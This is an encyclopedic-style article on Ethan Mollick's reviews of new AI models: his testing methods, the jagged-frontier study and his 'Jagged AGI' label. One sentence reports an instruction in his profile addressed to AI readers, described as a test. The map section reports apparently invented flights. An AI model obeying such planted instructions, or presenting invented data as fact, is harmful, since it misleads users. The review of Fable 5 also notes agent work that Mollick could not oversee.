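# Ethan Mollick's reviews of new AI models and his early access to them

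## Who Ethan Mollick is and how his reviews are made

Ethan Mollick is a professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. He tries out new artificial intelligence (AI) models and reviews them in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. Most of his reviews cover frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He often has early access, meaning the company lets him use a model before its public release, and he has published several reviews on release day.

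Mollick's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published in One Useful Thing on 23 April 2026 as *Sign of the future*, is fairly typical. He began by telling readers that he had had early access and thought the model was "a big deal". He then asked a range of models, from OpenAI's year-old o3 to the new GPT-5.5 Pro, to code a 3D simulation of a harbour town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD, with some viewer controls. He put every result in an online gallery so that readers could compare them. By his account, only GPT-5.5 Pro modelled a town that evolved, while the others only replaced buildings as the centuries passed. It finished in 20 minutes, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

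Mollick next gave GPT-5.5 hundreds of data files from his crowdfunding research in the early 2010s, which he had never written up. He asked for a new hypothesis, a sophisticated test of it and an academic paper, and had the paper after four prompts. He wrote that the literature and statistics were real, but the hypothesis was not very interesting and the usual doubts about causation remained. Still, he would have been very happy with the paper from a second-year doctoral student. He also asked for a complete tabletop roleplaying game and got a 101-page illustrated rulebook. The rules seemed to make sense, but he found the prose exhausting. He concluded from these results that AI is still improving fast and still fails in odd places. He stated in a footnote that he takes no money from AI companies.

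### The author and his readers

Mollick studied start-ups before he turned to AI. His Wharton profile, *Ethan Mollick*, lists him as an associate professor and co-director of the Generative AI Labs at Wharton, which build prototypes and research how people can benefit from AI. He has a doctorate and an MBA from MIT's management school. He co-founded a company before becoming an academic, teaches entrepreneurship, and advises organisations. His reviews reflect this background, as he is most exacting about business plans and social science papers. The profile also contains an instruction telling any AI system that reads it what to say about him, with a note that this is a test.

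His first book on AI, *Co-Intelligence*, came out in 2024 and was a bestseller. His next book on AI, *Co-Existence*, came out on 20 October 2026. In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, Mollick (2026) described the change between the two books as a shift from chatbots, which a person guides through each step, to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a prompt for each one. He started the newsletter a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, Mollick says he writes every post himself and asks an AI for comments only when he has a complete draft.

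The newsletter had 175,000 subscribers in September 2024, when TIME's *Ethan Mollick* (2024) put him on a list of the most influential people in AI and described his aim as helping the average person use it better. He also writes with managers in mind. In December 2024, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Mollick told firms to assign people to run each new model through the firms' own tests, since nobody else would do it for them. Many of his readers work in education, including Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) recommended Mollick's November 2026 review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, especially to AI sceptics. He added that he could not test the results himself, because he could not afford more than a few minutes of Fable at a time, but he thought it fair to assume that Mollick was honest.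 Many readers must be in the same position when an expensive model comes out.

Reviews are a small part of what Mollick publishes. His archive for 12 March to 20 October 2026 has twelve posts, and only two announce a new model in their headings. But one of them, on Claude Fable 5, got 2,218 likes, the most of the twelve.

### The jagged frontier

Mollick repeatedly refers in his reviews to the "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it fails. This boundary does not match how hard people find the tasks. The idea comes from an experiment that he and eight co-authors ran with Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. They posted the working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, on 18 September 2023.

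The team registered its plan in advance and recruited 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's individual contributors. Each consultant first did a baseline task without the experimental treatment. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions: no AI, access to OpenAI's GPT-4, or access to GPT-4 with an overview of how to write prompts. On 18 realistic consulting tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster, according to the abstract on Wharton's page. The quality of their work was more than 40% higher than in the control group. Consultants below the average performance threshold gained most, improving on their own scores by 43%, compared with 17% for those above it.

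The researchers also chose a task that looked about as hard but was beyond GPT-4's abilities. On this task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Because the researchers assigned the tool at random, the difference cannot be explained by careless people choosing to use it. They selected this single task for the purpose, so the experiment showed that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The percentages describe GPT-4 in 2023 and do not indicate how current models would perform.

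The paper distinguished two ways of working well with AI. Some consultants, whom the researchers called "Centaurs", gave some parts of the work to the AI and kept others. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout. The "jagged frontier" of the paper's title has lasted better than either label. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, discussing the similar phrase "jagged intelligence", conceded that he might have come across the earlier one. O'Toole, in *Phrase*, recorded the exchange for the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In November 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that everyone had adopted the term, in his introduction to a conversation with Mollick (Topol and Mollick, 2026, *Ethan Mollick on AI*).

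The experiment also gives a reason to review models this way. If a task's difficulty for people does not predict whether an AI can do it, a buyer cannot tell from a general description where a new model will fail. Mollick told TIME that nobody can say in advance what these systems are good or bad at, that no instruction manual is coming, and that a person needs about ten hours with a frontier model to get a feel for it. In his reviews, he does some of that work for readers.

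### The parts of a review

Mollick's reviews begin with early access to a model, which he usually mentions in the first sentence, as he did for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. He is vaguer about how long he had the model. In February 2025 he wrote in One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs* that he had been using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and xAI's Grok 3 "for the last few days". He said only that he had used Fable 5.2 quite a bit before the launch.

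Writing this early means working with incomplete information. He finished his GPT-5 review before OpenAI had released any official benchmark results (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). He apologised in advance for errors in his GPT-5.5 review because he did not yet know all the details of the launch. In his Claude 3.7 review, he wrongly placed the model in a new generation, which he defined by the amount of computing power used in training. Anthropic contacted him about the error after publication, and he corrected the post and added a note about it at the top.

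Mollick's reviews seldom contain more than a handful of demonstrations. He prints his prompts, which tend to be short, casual and loosely punctuated, and where he can, he links to the results, such as a game, a website, a paper or a body of code. Readers can therefore examine the results and, with a subscription, try the same prompts, although the same prompt will not produce the same result twice. He prefers demonstrations to benchmark scores. In *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3*, published on One Useful Thing the day Google launched Gemini 3, he said he would show progress rather than give benchmark numbers, and called AI benchmarking "a mess". In an earlier post, *On Jagged AGI*, he had complained that the available tests were designed for humans and that an AI's score can change a great deal with the phrasing of the questions.

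Mollick judges research papers and business plans as an expert, since he marks such work for a living, but he judges software more like an ordinary customer. In *GPT-5*, a post on One Useful Thing, he described a 3D building simulator that the model made for him and said he had never looked at its code. It worked when he used it, and when it broke he pasted in the error message. This is good evidence that a non-programmer can get a working program, but readers can't learn much from it about how well the program is built.

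Every review also reports failures, but the kind of failure has changed. GPT-5 was arbitrary about which requests it reasoned through carefully. Gemini 3 wrote a paper whose statistical methods needed work and whose theory went beyond what the data supported. In One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, on Claude Fable 5, the complaints were the price, the odd prose style, and safeguards that passed requests to a weaker model at the slightest hint of a security topic. Five months later, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found mostly lapses of taste and judgement, and admitted that these are harder to describe than simple errors. They are also harder to find, because almost anyone can look up a reference and discover that it was invented, but it takes someone who knows the field to see that a hypothesis is dull.

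Mollick's reviews end with a claim about where AI is going, and these claims go furthest beyond his demonstrations. He concluded from GPT-5 that AI had begun to do things unasked, from Gemini 3 that the chatbot was giving way to a digital co-worker, and from Fable 5 that his own part had shrunk to that of a patron: "I no longer steer; I commission." He works with AI daily, and the demonstrations support these observations as far as his own work goes. His remark in the GPT-5.5 review that gains in capability "appear to be accelerating" has less support. The harbour towns show that newer models do better on one prompt, but they cannot show that the rate of improvement is rising.

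### Models, apps and harnesses

The model is only partly responsible for some of these changes, so Mollick has asked readers to think of AI as three connected things. He had set out this scheme by February 2026, when a blog summarised it in *Ethan Mollick's guide to AI in the agentic era* (2026). The model is the AI itself, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The app is the product people use to access the model, such as the ChatGPT website or a desktop program like Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The harness consists of the tools a model can use and the software that connects it to them. With the right tools, a model can search the web, run code, make images or operate a computer.

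The distinction matters because one model can produce very different work in different settings. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a switch that chose among several models of different strength. Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that when he asked it for a drawing in code, about two-thirds of his attempts got a quick, poor answer, and the rest went to a model that reasoned for a few seconds and drew much better. Someone who tried GPT-5 only once could have judged it good or poor depending on which model answered.

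Three months later, Mollick reviewed Gemini 3 together with Antigravity, a program Google launched alongside it in which agents work on the user's own computer. He gave it a folder with all his newsletter posts and asked for a website showing which of his predictions had come true. The agent searched the web, built the site, and took over his browser to check that it worked. It also asked him to approve a plan, and he wrote that he felt in control because he could see what it was doing. He did not feel in control when he used Fable 5 in Claude Code. On one project the model worked for nine and a half hours, and on another it started further agents to do research and check one another's results, making hundreds of small decisions that he neither saw nor approved. His earlier reviews had mainly assessed how good an answer was, but he was now also assessing what it is like to supervise the work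 and how much of it a supervisor can see.

This makes the reviews more realistic, since people use models inside apps, but it also makes it difficult to tell how much of a result is due to the model. The illustrated rulebook in the GPT-5.5 review depended on OpenAI's new image generator, which Mollick counts as part of the harness. A better image generator would have improved the book with no change to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 wrote the crowdfunding paper in Codex, and Mollick then got comments on it from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was available only on the website, and fed them back into Codex. Typing the same request into a single chat window would therefore not repeat his test.

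### The main reviews since February 2025

The table gives the date of each review and what is known about Mollick's use of the model before release. Two of the dates come from Willison's weblog (2025). Willison quoted the April 2025 post under its date and the Gemini 3 post in his entry for 18 November.

| Date | Model | Company | Use before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 | Anthropic; xAI | Implied for Claude 3.7, which he had used for a few days by release day |
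| 20 April 2025 | o3 and Gemini 2.5 | OpenAI; Google | Post appeared four days after the release of o3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Google | Implied: he had "been testing" it by launch day |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Yes |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Yes |

Unlike the others, the April 2025 post is closer to an essay than to a launch review. In it, Mollick called o3 and Gemini 2.5 a "Jagged AGI", his term for AI that is general and often superhuman, yet unreliable enough to need human experts. He used the term again in his review of Fable 5.2, which has the same date as Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three weeks later, in *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) wrote about the companies that use AI models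 rather than the models themselves. Executives told him that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive while the rest of the firm struggled to adjust.

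## How he tests a model, from the otter picture to projects that run for hours

Mollick's tests range from a six-word request for a picture to software projects that take a model all day. The short tests are easy to repeat on every new model, while the long projects are closer to the work people want done but much harder to check.

### The otter test

The otter test began on a flight. Mollick was trying out an image generator beside his teenage daughter, who loved otters, while the wifi wasn't working. He typed "otter on a plane using wifi" just as the connection came back, and the thread of results went viral. In *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, posted on One Useful Thing on 2 June 2025, he used the same request to show how image generators had changed.

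The main series comes from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. At the start of 2022 it produced melted fur, and by the end of that year it produced a visible otter with too many fingers and a weird keyboard. The 2023 otter could pass for a photograph, but the keyboard and the plane's windows were still wrong. Lighting and positioning improved in 2024, and Mollick called the realism of the 2025 picture excellent. He also included a 2021 picture from an older system, VQGAN + CLIP, for comparison.

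The prompt tests whether a generator can combine things that rarely appear together. The generator has to put an animal in a seat, give it something to do with its paws, and suggest wifi, which is invisible, with a laptop or phone. Mollick judges the results by eye, and for the June 2025 post he picked the best of the first four images each time. Many people use image generators this way, but it makes an unreliable generator look more reliable than it is. If a generator got the picture right on 30% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, at least one of the four images would be right 76% of the time.

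The otter test also has no single correct answer. When Mollick asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw the scene in TikZ, a programming language for scientific diagrams, it put the otter on the wing. He thought it had taken "on a plane" too literally. A reader of One Useful Thing asked why no picture showed a plane using wifi with an otter on it, which the reader took to be the literal meaning.

Mollick used TikZ because models get very little training material on drawing with it, so they have to work out where the shapes go. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview* (One Useful Thing, November 2025), he compared his otter test with Simon Willison's habit of asking every model for a pelican on a bicycle. Text models have to draw the pelican by writing code, so Willison's test is closer to the TikZ otter than to the photographs.

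By then Mollick thought otters on planes had become too easy. In his GPT-5.5 review of April 2026, he asked OpenAI's new image model for pictures about the test itself. It drew an otter scientist presenting the results, the first page of an academic paper on the subject, and a labeled gallery of otters in the styles of painters from Titian to Rothko. He wrote in One Useful Thing that this would have been impossible a few months earlier.

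Once every good model can draw the otter, the original prompt no longer distinguishes them. The harder versions do, but they measure other skills, mainly laying out text and imitating painters, and there are no earlier results for comparison. A commenter on the review objected that the otter test had never measured reasoning. The commenter had asked 12 systems whether someone with a dirty car should walk or drive to a carwash 100 feet away, and counted 6 passes in 29 runs.

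### One prompt for many models

Mollick also gives the same coding prompt to several language models. In his GPT-5.5 review, he asked for a "procedurally generated" simulation of a harbour town, in which the program builds the town from rules without anyone placing each house. Besides OpenAI's models, he included Kimi K2.6, which he considered the best model that anyone can download and run.

Because the programs are in a public gallery, readers can try them and disagree with him. His main finding was that only GPT-5.5 Pro modelled an evolving town. That is a fair criterion, since he had asked for the town's evolution. He also asked for the town to look beautiful, which is a matter of taste. The times he gave for GPT-5.5 Pro and its predecessor are weaker evidence, because he reported only one for each, and a model's speed can depend on how busy the company's servers are. He chose coding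 because models are best at it, so the harbour town is little evidence of how well they do tasks that are hard for them.

Readers can sometimes judge part of a result without relying on taste. In the November 2025 essay, Mollick asked four models for a paragraph about someone who has only 47 words left to speak in their life and is holding their newborn. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the words, which anyone can verify. His other comments, such as calling GPT-5 Thinking a "fairly wild stylist", depend on his knowledge of how these models usually write.

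Mollick chose the prompts in these examples himself, but he has also recommended a way for others to choose theirs in advance. In *Gradually, then Suddenly*, Mollick (2024) argued that what often matters is when a technology passes a threshold of capability. He advised people and organisations to keep an "impossibility list" of things that their own experiments show AI cannot do but almost can, and to try everything on it again when a new model comes out. His example, which Willison (2024) quoted on his weblog, was a satisfying puzzle or mystery.

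The list is useful because the tester writes down each task before seeing what the new model does well. But a model that fails once may pass on the next attempt, so a pass by the new model means little unless the old one is tested again and still fails. And because the list contains only failures, it can't show that a new model has become worse at something.

### Long projects in his own field

Mollick's longest tests are projects he would otherwise need a research assistant or a programmer to do. In June 2024 he argued in One Useful Thing that experts are the best judges of AI output in their own field, because they can easily see whether it is good and what is wrong with it. He gave the example of an AI tutor that he could tell was failing because it didn't find out what the student knew.

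For the crowdfunding paper, he gave GPT-5.5 anonymised data and research notes in a mix of Stata, CSV, Excel and Word files, which the model had to sort out before it could test anything. Mollick had collected the data and knows the literature, so his complaint that the hypothesis was dull is credible. His statement that the references and statistics were real is credible for the same reason, although he didn't describe how he checked them. He first wrote that the paper would have pleased him from a second-year doctoral student, but a few paragraphs later he more generously called it "near PhD-quality". The count of four prompts also leaves out his work collecting the data, which a student might have had to do.

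He was again working in his own field when he had Claude Fable 5 build a program called Concord. Researchers often have to turn messy answers into scores, for example by rating how innovative an idea is. They ask several people to score each answer, then compare the scores statistically to see whether they can trust them. AI might be able to do this work, but checking its scores against human ones is difficult and expensive. Mollick had Fable write a 19-page design document and then carry it out. Nine and a half hours later, he had software that takes in several datasets, calibrates human and AI scores, and analyses the results.

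He found some errors and omissions, which were partly due to the design he had asked for, and had the model correct them. He wrote in One Useful Thing that he had spent only an hour on the results and that a software engineer would fix any remaining bugs. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one reader called this a dangerous and unrealistic assumption. Another asked whether the code was documented, tested and secure. A third defended the model and said no developer they knew could have built Concord from that document in the same time.

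These readers may all be right. Mollick is an expert on the research that Concord is for, but he isn't a software engineer. In an hour he could see whether the program did roughly what he wanted, but he could hardly check every calculation. A stronger test would be to run Concord on data whose correct results he already knew.

### The travel-time map

Fable 5 also made Mollick an isochrone map, and in this case many other people looked for mistakes. This kind of map has lines joining the places that a traveller can reach from a starting point in the same time. Mollick dates the first one, which showed journeys from London, to 1881. Making one requires thousands of journey times and many small decisions about how to combine them. Mollick had tried the task on many earlier models, and none had done "an even halfway useful job".

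He asked Fable for a beautiful, fully researched map on which he could pick a city and see lines based on real data. The map had to account for flights, travel to and from airports, trains, driving and walking. The data did not have to be live, and Fable could start with a few cities. Fable proposed imitating the 1881 map, he agreed, and it worked on its own for several hours.

Fable started other AI agents to look up travel times. Mollick believed they were mostly Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model. They retrieved more than 2,200 specific flights, schedules for trains from the French TGV to the Japanese Shinkansen, and road speeds for each country from academic papers. Meanwhile, Fable wrote the program. It then started more agents to check the code and kept notes on its progress.

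The map worked, but Mollick noticed that many remote places, such as those in Greenland, had only estimated times. He told Fable to "actually get travel times to remote airports and locations". This time it set up groups of agents that did research and tested one another's results. They looked up how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island, in the Pacific, and found a route from Ottawa to Grise Fiord in the Canadian Arctic. Mollick asked for a few more changes, including other ways of displaying the data, then published the map with its methods and sources.

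Within hours, readers on Hacker News reported errors. One said the map showed many flights in their region that did not exist, including some that never had, so old timetables could not be the cause. The same reader thought the routes were wrong because they hopped between local airports when it would be quicker to go to a major hub and take a faster aircraft. The reader added that travellers clear immigration at the first airport they reach in a country, not the last, and that an hour is too short for a connection where even transit passengers must clear it. Another reader found that the map appeared to show most of northwestern Canada as reachable by road, although Google Maps showed hardly any roads there. A third thought the map was beautiful and went further than some earlier human attempts.

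These comments are short, and the readers listed no flights that others could look up. If the readers are right, the map has two kinds of fault, which would not simply cancel out. An invented flight or road makes the places it serves seem closer than they are, while a rule for choosing routes that ignores hubs can make places anywhere seem further away.

Mollick caught the estimates because he could see them on the map. Anybody who doesn't know the region would have trouble telling an invented flight from a real one, and the agents that tested one another's results apparently missed the estimates too. He isn't an expert on airline timetables, so he was judging the map much as any customer would. The agents collected 2,200 flights, but that figure doesn't show how many were correct. For his Fable 5.2 review five months later, he used other AI models as well as his own reading to check a website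 about a literature course.

### The case for informal tests

Mollick knows that these tests are informal, and he has defended them. In February 2024 he called his review of Google's Gemini Advanced "tasting notes", a term that Willison liked. He defended the tests more fully in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, which starts with the faults of benchmarks. Many have public questions and answers, which can end up in a model's training data. The same could happen to a prompt as well known as the otter. It is also often unclear what a benchmark measures. MMLU-Pro, a popular one, includes a question about the title of a 1979 live album by the rock band Cheap Trick. Nobody knows whether going from 84% to 85% is as hard as going from 40% to 41%, and errors in the questions may make a perfect score impossible.

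Mollick accepts that benchmarks, taken together, seem to measure some underlying ability. But the few robust ones cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so people who want a model for writing, business advice or empathy get little help from them. He thinks that a person who uses many models can learn to recognise differences that are hard to put into words. He calls judging models this way "benchmarking on vibes". He also lists its weaknesses, which are that a model gives different answers each time, a better prompt might get a better result, and the tester relies on feelings instead of measurements.

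Mollick thinks this can be enough for individuals, but he tells organisations to do much more, using OpenAI's GDPval study as an example. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote realistic tasks that would take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other experts then did the tasks. A third group spent over an hour grading the work on each question, without knowing which came from a person.

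Mollick ran a smaller repeated test himself. He gave several models a pitch for GuacaDrone, an imaginary company that delivers guacamole by drone, and asked each ten times to rate it from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they varied widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores, and Mollick would have given it 2 at most. Because he repeated the question, he could tell a model's usual rating from a chance one, which his launch reviews seldom allow.

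### How much the answers vary

The best evidence that repetition matters comes from Mollick's own lab. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 doctoral-level science questions with four possible answers each. They asked each model every question 100 times in each of four wordings, which gave 19,800 answers per wording. The answers varied even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero.

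GPT-4o's score depended heavily on what counted as a pass. With the standard wording, when a pass meant answering a question correctly in at least 51 of 100 tries, the model passed 22 percentage points more questions than the 25% expected from guessing once. The margin fell to 11 points when a pass required 90 correct answers, and to 5 points, too small to be statistically significant, when it required all 100. Comparing that last result with 25% is harsh, because a random guesser would have practically no chance of getting a question right 100 times in a row. Even so, the model clearly got many questions right only some of the time.

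The researchers also compared prompts that began with "Please" with prompts that began with "I order you". The polite version raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another, but the model's accuracy over the whole benchmark did not differ significantly between the two. A demonstration in a review is more like one of those questions than the whole benchmark. With a slightly different prompt or a second run, two similar models might have ranked in the opposite order in the harbour town test. A very large gap between models is less likely to be due to luck.

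Both models were already behind the frontier in early 2025, and Meincke and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to larger models. In a more recent example, *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested whether instructions written for a particular profession help a model with scientific tasks. On 280 questions, the instructions raised the score by 1.8 percentage points in one run, by 0.4 in another and not at all in a third. The differences are small, but somebody who had done only the first run would have reported an improvement.

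A single run can still prove that something is possible, for example that GPT-5.5 Pro can produce a harbour town that evolves. But a person deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how often it succeeds. Repeating a nine-hour project many times would be very expensive for Mollick, and readers such as Downes can't afford to do it even once.

Blind judging would take less work. Mollick knows which model produced each result, and he may expect the newest to be the best. For the harbour town, a colleague could have removed the models' names before Mollick compared the programs.

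Mollick also chooses which results to show, and early access might influence that choice. He wrote in One Useful Thing that Fable 5 had beaten nearly every other public model he had used "in experiment after experiment", but that many of the most impressive results would interest only a few readers, so he showed some games as a more entertaining example. This makes sense in a newsletter, but readers don't learn how many experiments he ran or how many went badly.

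In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI and judged the results by the standard the group sets for its employees. None of the models met it, including Fable 5.2, which had greatly impressed Mollick that same month. Both judgments can be right, because a model may do remarkable work on some projects and still fall short on the tasks a particular employer needs done.

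## His claim that the best models are a "Jagged AGI"

Mollick first wrote of a "Jagged AGI" in April 2025, about OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In November 2026 he applied the label to Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model, but he defined the term differently and reported a different kind of failure.

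### The argument of April 2025

Mollick wrote in *On Jagged AGI* that everyone agrees AGI has something to do with AI performing tasks at a human level, but that there is no agreement on whether this means the level of an average person or an expert, or on how many tasks and which kinds an AI would have to master. He argued that o3 and Gemini 2.5 perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained them for, but fail at some very mundane ones. He concluded that people could credibly see them as a "Jagged AGI", but wrote "I really don't know" about whether they were AGI without qualification.

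His main demonstration was a prompt about a cheese shop. About a year earlier, for his book, he had asked GPT-4 for marketing slogans for one. He now asked o3 for 20 slogans for a mail-order cheese shop, criteria for choosing the best, a financial and marketing plan, an analysis of the competition, a logo, and a mock-up of a website offering five to ten cheeses. o3 did all this from one prompt in less than two minutes. Mollick pointed out that his instructions were vague and that the model needed common sense to carry them out.

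He also gave o3 photographs and told it to "be a geo-guesser". It zoomed in on parts of the pictures, searched the web and worked out the locations in several steps. He uploaded a large spreadsheet about historical machine learning systems and asked o3 to figure out what it was and write a statistical report. o3 produced a full analysis, though he had to give some feedback to improve the PDF.

These examples are good evidence of breadth but weaker evidence of quality. Mollick didn't discuss whether the cheese shop's finances made sense, or how many photographs o3 placed correctly. The examples are also weak evidence that the models can do things nobody trained them to do. Marketing plans and shop websites are common online, and OpenAI has not published o3's training data, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the task were new to it. The comparison with GPT-4 is also inexact, because the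 second prompt asked for much more and o3 had tools for searching, coding and making images.

Mollick was partly responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had declared that o3 was AGI. In *A note on o3 and AGI*, Cowen wrote that the model "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He had asked it why Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why early works by the painter David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and how President Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. Cowen thought human experts would struggle to do as well, and he had discussed the Burliuk question with the man at the centre of that market. He admitted that o3 makes mistakes and that simple questions can trick it, and he didn't mind if other people preferred not to call it AGI. He and Mollick agreed on most of the facts, but Mollick thought the failures mattered enough to include them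 in the name.

### Why o3 got the surgeon riddle wrong

Mollick's example of a failure was o3's answer to an altered version of an old riddle. In the original, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother, and people who miss this have usually assumed that surgeons are men. The altered version, which Mollick traced to Colin Fraser and Riley Goodside, leaves out the father, and the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!", so there is nothing to explain. o3 still firmly answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

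According to Mollick, the original appeared so often in o3's training data that the model failed, at least initially, to treat the new version as a new problem. This is plausible because a language model learns from patterns in text, and the two versions have almost the same wording, even though changing "can't" to "can" reverses the meaning.

A reader of the post suggested that o3 had read past the change as it does typing errors, and some other readers admitted making the same mistake. That makes the error look less stupid, since people who mistype a question usually want an answer to the one they meant. But o3 didn't mention that it had corrected anything, so the user still got a confident wrong answer. Telling the model that the wording is exact would help test the reader's explanation. If it then answered correctly, it had probably taken the change for a slip.

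In either case, the riddle weakens Mollick's claim about generality. If a model still gives the familiar answer after someone changes a few words, its success with the cheese shop may also depend heavily on familiar examples. But he was right that one silly mistake doesn't cancel out o3's success on harder problems.

### The dispute over the definition

One reader asked in the comments whether it was intellectually honest to call these models a Jagged AGI. The reader cited OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and considered it a plain fact that no existing AI met even this definition, which the reader thought was watered down. Mollick replied that the label was obviously debatable, and that OpenAI's definition set a very high bar compared with others. He thought it would be dishonest to deny that current AI, whatever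 people called it, was good enough to have a serious impact even if it never improved.

The reader was right about OpenAI's definition. In April 2025, o3 could not do most paid work on its own, and Mollick didn't argue that it could. He replied instead by talking about impact, and another reader pointed out that the locomotive had a real impact too. A locomotive does only one thing, so Mollick's case depends on how general the models are, and his demonstrations supported that part least.

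The word "jagged" also makes the claim difficult to refute. A few bad failures on ordinary intellectual tasks count against the claim that a model is AGI, but a Jagged AGI is expected to fail at some tasks, so both successes and failures fit the label. Mollick required a Jagged AGI to be superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but he didn't say how many areas would be enough. He even allowed that a good enough Jagged AGI might beat humans at every task, including those it is weak in, though such a system would hardly need the human experts who are part of his definition.

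Still, the word "jagged" adds something useful, which is that a model that succeeds at a hard task may fail at an easy one, so somebody who knows the subject should check its work. Evidence that models fail only at things people also find hard would count against calling them jagged in Mollick's sense.

Whether to call these models "AGI" is mostly a choice of words. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* (2025), an essay from around the time of GPT-5's launch that August, started from similar facts but concluded that current AIs are not AGI. Its author admitted to not knowing what was missing, but suggested memory, continuous learning, and possibly judgement and insight. Mollick's own tests later found that models lacked good judgement.

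### "Almost" AGI in November 2026

In his review of Fable 5.2, Mollick defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He noted that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. By this standard, he called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or Jagged AGI.

This is clearer than the 2025 version, because a model can clearly fail to meet it. It also establishes that a Jagged AGI is less than AGI, which he had left open before. But there is no complete list of intellectual tasks, so nobody can check whether a model has mastered most of them. The same label also now covers both o3, which failed a riddle, and a model that can direct other agents for days, so readers can learn little from it about how much AI improved in between.

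Mollick first asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with readers at launch, and told it to be "amazingly clever". Without any feedback from him, it made a short video with a twist ending, entirely in code. He judged the video to be at the level of a human expert making a film with code alone. Very few people make films that way, so it's hard to know what that level is.

AI companies have put a lot of work into code and video, so he tried other areas to see whether the model was general. He asked Fable to make a game console out of his Codex Micro, a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys that is meant for use with ChatGPT. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and worked out how to colour the keys and read the knob and joystick. It wrote six games, including one in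 which the player cracks a safe by turning the knob, and they worked first time. This is better evidence of generality than the cheese shop, because Fable had to work out how an unfamiliar device behaved.

For the business test, Mollick asked for a company that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they go out to bid. Fable read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to receive the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable put the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

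Fable then asked whether it could start sending public-records requests to local governments, and Mollick told it to produce only a demo. He worried that the business would charge customers for something poor. That was responsible, but it means he tested only the plan for a business. He thought he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week, much more than 20 minutes a month.

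The literature course reconstructed one that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick wanted a version that was fun and taught people about poetry. Fable built a website covering each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick thought this would have taken people months.

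But the first version was accurate and joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests, and Mollick told Fable it had made "a brutal slog". The next version included a childish game in which the user rang bells. When he asked for explanations of why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable wrote confident readings that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable made each correction in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed out the problem.

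He also asked Fable for original research in entrepreneurship. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that on first reading he thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. This was a clear advance, since in April he had found GPT-5.5's hypothesis about crowdfunding dull. But Fable responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

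### The 3D worlds and their rulebook

In Mollick's largest test, Fable and a large group of other agents drew a collection of 3D worlds entirely in code, without ready-made models or images. One was a valley of denim with a giant zip running through it. His prompt named three kinds of agent, for art, code and reviewing. According to 凤凰网, the agents made 328 worlds in the first two days, and by the tenth day a lead agent was running 28 teams. Claude estimated that the project took about 25,000 agent tasks, most of them as small as scoring one picture.

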